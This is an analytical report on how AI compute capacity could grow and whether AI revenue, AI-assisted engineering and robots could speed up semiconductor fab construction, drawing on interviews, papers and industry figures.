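Installed AI computing capacity would grow even if annual chip production stopped rising. Patel's figures imply about 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Adding a constant 30 gigawatts a year would bring the total to 170 gigawatts by the end of 2029, before subtracting retired chips, and the newer chips would do more computing per watt. On Patel's path, a laboratory that stopped training for all of 2027 but kept its contracts would return with 2.7 times as much computing capacity as it had when it stopped. It could then train a much larger model straight away, so a one-year pause could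 delay progress by less than a year.

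## Whether AI could speed up chip production

AI could help to relieve its own chip shortage in two ways. Revenue from AI services can pay for more fabs, and AI systems can do some of the work of designing chips, building fabs and running them. Both are feedback loops, because the extra chips bring in more revenue and do more work, which can lead to still more chips. The speed of a loop depends on how much each round adds and how long the round takes:

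yearly growth = (capacity after a round ÷ capacity before it)^(1 ÷ years per round)

If each round triples capacity and takes three years, capacity grows 44% a year. If each round takes only 19 months, capacity doubles every year.

### AI revenue and new fabs

Both of those times are realistic for a fab paid for by AI revenue. On the schedules given earlier, the first chips arrive about three years after work starts on bare ground, or after about 19 months if an empty cleanroom is ready. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years for building a fab.

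More revenue would not shorten these times much, because the industry already has the money. In their 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and Dean pointed out that Nvidia's earnings for that year could cover TSMC's capex for the previous three. More revenue can, however, lead chipmakers to start more fabs at once. Investors can also borrow against future revenue and begin the next fab before the last one has earned anything, so total capacity can grow faster than the formula implies.

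### Three ways for AI labour to add computing power

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes between feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. The times in the table come from the fab and chip schedules given earlier.

| Feedback through | What AI labour improves | When the extra computing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The algorithms that train and run models | As soon as existing chips run the new software |
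| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | After at least four to six months of fabrication and packaging |
| Chip production | The number of fabs and tools, and their output | After 19 months to three years for a new fab |

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, expects software to improve first. In a 2023 interview on Dwarkesh Podcast, he noted that better software upgrades every chip already in use, while a better design helps only the chips made from then on. If the world had 50 gigawatts of computing capacity and added 30 in a year, software that was twice as efficient would double the useful output of all 80 gigawatts. Doubling the work per watt of only the new chips would raise total output by 38%.

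Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* studies the period between a finished chip design and mass production. This period limits how quickly better chips can help design their successors. Nvidia's H100, B200 and Rubin came out about two years apart, so AI could shorten the cycle considerably before fabrication time became the limit.

### Shulman's case for much faster fabs

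In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview, Shulman bases his argument on wages, comparing an H100 that costs about $30,000 with a skilled worker who earns $100 an hour. He thinks the chip does roughly as much computation as a human brain, although it has less memory. If software could make the chip's work as good as the worker's, the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous use.

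At that value, it would make sense to build fabs in ways that now look wasteful. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and owned fabs and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. TSMC receives about $2,250 for the dies and packaging in a B200, so the increase would add roughly $3,200 to the chip's cost. An AI system that earned $100 an hour would make that back in 32 hours.

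In his 2023 interview, Shulman allowed for an even larger increase. He suggested that capital costs could rise tenfold if industry had to double within a year, because a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so mostly in its first year. He expected cheap AI labour, larger production runs and better technology to offset the increase.

Building faster also raises the price of scarce tools and skills. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the extra cost of rapid expansion rises with the square of the pace for ordinary capital, but with the third to fifth power for computing. Doubling the pace would then multiply the total extra cost by 8 to 32, or the extra cost per fab by 4 to 16. If building quickly normally adds 10% to a fab's cost, building at twice that pace would add 40–160%. These exponents are assumptions, not measurements. Current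 margins would cover even a 160% increase, since a fab's output is worth an estimated 8 to 19 times its capex to the supply chain.

Shulman's weakest assumption is the $100 an hour. Anthropic's highest reported revenue from serving customers, $50 million a year per megawatt, works out to about $12 an hour for each GB300, a much more powerful chip than the H100. At $100 an hour, a gigawatt of these chips would bring in $420 billion a year.

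In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel made a lower estimate while talking to Dylan Patel on Dwarkesh Podcast. If a gigawatt could do the work of a million office workers, each worth $100,000 a year, the total would be $100 billion a year, which he found surprisingly low. Dylan Patel added that a million extra software engineers would push down the price of software engineering. Shulman's argument therefore applies to a future in which AI can do whole jobs and demand for its work stays strong as supply grows, and applies less to what fabs are worth now.

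If AI labour were as valuable as Shulman expects, chipmakers would have much less reason to fear that new fabs would sit idle. TSMC has underestimated AI demand before. In 2023 it said that AI chips provided 6% of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman thought that forecast was too low, and the share was already in the high teens by 2025.

Another obstacle is the shortage of trained workers. Companies need time to recruit and teach new staff, and may have to dismiss them if orders fall. Shulman thinks AI could supply the missing skills by directing people as they do the physical work. A worker with no chipmaking experience could wear a headset with a camera while an AI system explained each step.

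Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of rapid industrial growth, starting with AI-directed human labour, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology. AI-directed labour would help at projects like TSMC's first Arizona fab, where a lack of experienced installers contributed to a long delay. It would also weaken the limit that Negele and colleagues put on chip production, which they based on a shortage of skilled people. But much of the skill in installing tools comes from practice, and an AI system would need data from real installations to learn it.

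### Measured gains so far

Chipmakers already use AI and related software in several parts of chip production. Most published figures come from companies that sell or use the software.

**Chip design.** Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Google has used the system for its TPUs. But researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did as well or better. Google replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system properly. Arranging the blocks is only one part of designing a chip, so saving months on it may not make the chip ready months earlier.

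Before a fab can print a chip, software has to adjust the pattern on each mask to allow for the way light bends, a step called computational lithography. In 2023, Nvidia claimed that its cuLitho software did this 40 times as fast as ordinary processors, cutting the work on a mask from two weeks to one night. TSMC has since adopted it. Most of the gain came from moving the calculation to GPUs, although Nvidia later said AI had doubled the speed again. If making and packaging the chips takes four to six months, two weeks is 8–11% of the total time, including mask preparation.

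**Process development.** In 2023, the toolmaker Lam Research published a more informative experiment, also in *Nature*. Engineers and algorithms competed to find settings for a simulated machine that etches deep, narrow holes, and each test cost money. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms alone beat that result in fewer than 5% of attempts. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm took over, the cost fell by about half. The experiment measured the cost of tests on a simulated process, so the time saved in a real fab could be smaller.

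TSMC claims a saving of more than 20% in validating new tools, but no published data supports the figure.

**Scheduling.** Better planning can add only a little to the output of a full fab, because its tools are already busy most of the time. It could, however, shorten the time wafers spend waiting.

The Lam experiment suggests that AI will improve yield more by choosing better tests than by analysing results faster. In the earlier example of a new process, analysing results ten times as fast would raise the number of correction rounds only from 2.7 to 3.0 a year. Removing 50% of the defects in each round instead of 30% would halve the time needed to reach a good yield.

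### Why faster engineering may not be enough

If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, it could plan the building, write control software, analyse defects and prepare training for technicians faster. But contractors would still have to pour concrete and wait about a month for it to reach full strength. Some faults in newly installed tools would appear only after weeks of use. Test wafers would still need months in the fab, because nobody can simulate a thousand or more interacting steps well enough to predict every defect.

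Under this assumption about AI, one estimate from inside the chip industry is that annual growth in advanced chip capacity would rise from 14% to about 17–18% over the next two to three years, an increase of only 20–30% in the growth rate. This estimate is an informed guess and does not come from a model.

The estimate is less pessimistic than it looks for two reasons. First, its baseline growth rate is lower than the roughly 30% a year that JPMorgan's forecasts imply for 2027 and 2028. The same improvement would raise 30% growth to 36–39%, and after four years capacity would be 3.4 to 3.7 times its starting level instead of 2.9 times. Second, the estimate covers too short a period for most of the possible benefit to appear. New fabs take so long to build that within three years AI could do little except improve existing ones and speed up projects already under way.

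Shulman describes a later period, when AI can do nearly every job and industry has had time to respond, so both views could be right. They differ most on how soon capable robots will arrive and whether toolmakers can expand as fast as fabs.

### A four-year project with faster engineering

How much AI could speed up a single fab project depends on how much of the schedule is engineering. The table divides a four-year project, from detailed design to full capacity, into time for engineering, which AI could shorten, and time for physical work, which it could not. It counts only work that delays the next stage. The split is an assumption, since chipmakers do not publish one.

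| Stage | Engineering, months | Physical work, months |
|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 6 | 0 |
| Building and cleanroom | 2 | 12 |
| Tool delivery and installation | 2 | 8 |
| Qualification and test wafers | 3 | 3 |
| Rise to full capacity | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | **16** | **32** |

If AI makes the engineering s times as fast, the project takes

32 + 16 ÷ s months

Halving the engineering time brings the project to full capacity in 40 months instead of 48. Doing the engineering ten times faster saves just over 14 months. Even if the engineering took no time, the physical work would still take 32 months.

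The saving depends heavily on the split:

| Engineering's share of the four years | Months saved if AI halves it | Months saved at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 11 |
| 33% | 8 | 14 |
| 50% | 12 | 22 |

For a fab that makes a gigawatt of chips a year, gaining eight months would be worth about $5 billion to the supply chain if the whole income stream came that much earlier, and $9–18 billion if the fab would otherwise have lost those months of output for good.

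Faster projects also let a company finish more fabs. If TSMC kept the same number under way and each took 40 months instead of 48, it would finish 20% more every year. At ten times the engineering speed, it would finish 43% more. Toolmakers would have to deliver more machines to equip them. If the extra fabs needed EUV machines in the same proportion, a 20% increase in fabs would mean that ASML's possible output for 2028 would have to rise from 110 machines to 132. Carl Zeiss would then have to make about 2,400 mirrors, roughly twice as many as this year. AI would need to speed up those companies too, or tools for the new cleanrooms would be delayed.

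### What robots would change

Robots could shorten some of the physical work. In the example, construction and tool installation take 20 months. If robots halved that and AI halved the engineering, the project would take 30 months, 18 fewer than today. Builders can already save some of this time without robots by paying for night shifts.

Building enough robots would take time. Shulman said in 2023 that the world made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, compared with more than 60 million cars. He calculated that if the car industry switched to robots, it could produce enough machinery by weight for a billion human-sized robots a year. American industry took several years to switch to military production during the Second World War, though Shulman thinks AI could manage such a change better. He expects that robots could eventually double their numbers in less than a year. At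 that rate, they could expand the factories that make tools and parts, which would matter more than finishing each fab a few months earlier.

Robots would change less inside a working fab, where automated systems already carry wafers between machines and people mostly maintain and repair the equipment. They might do those repairs faster and bring less dust into the cleanroom, but each wafer would still have to pass through every step.
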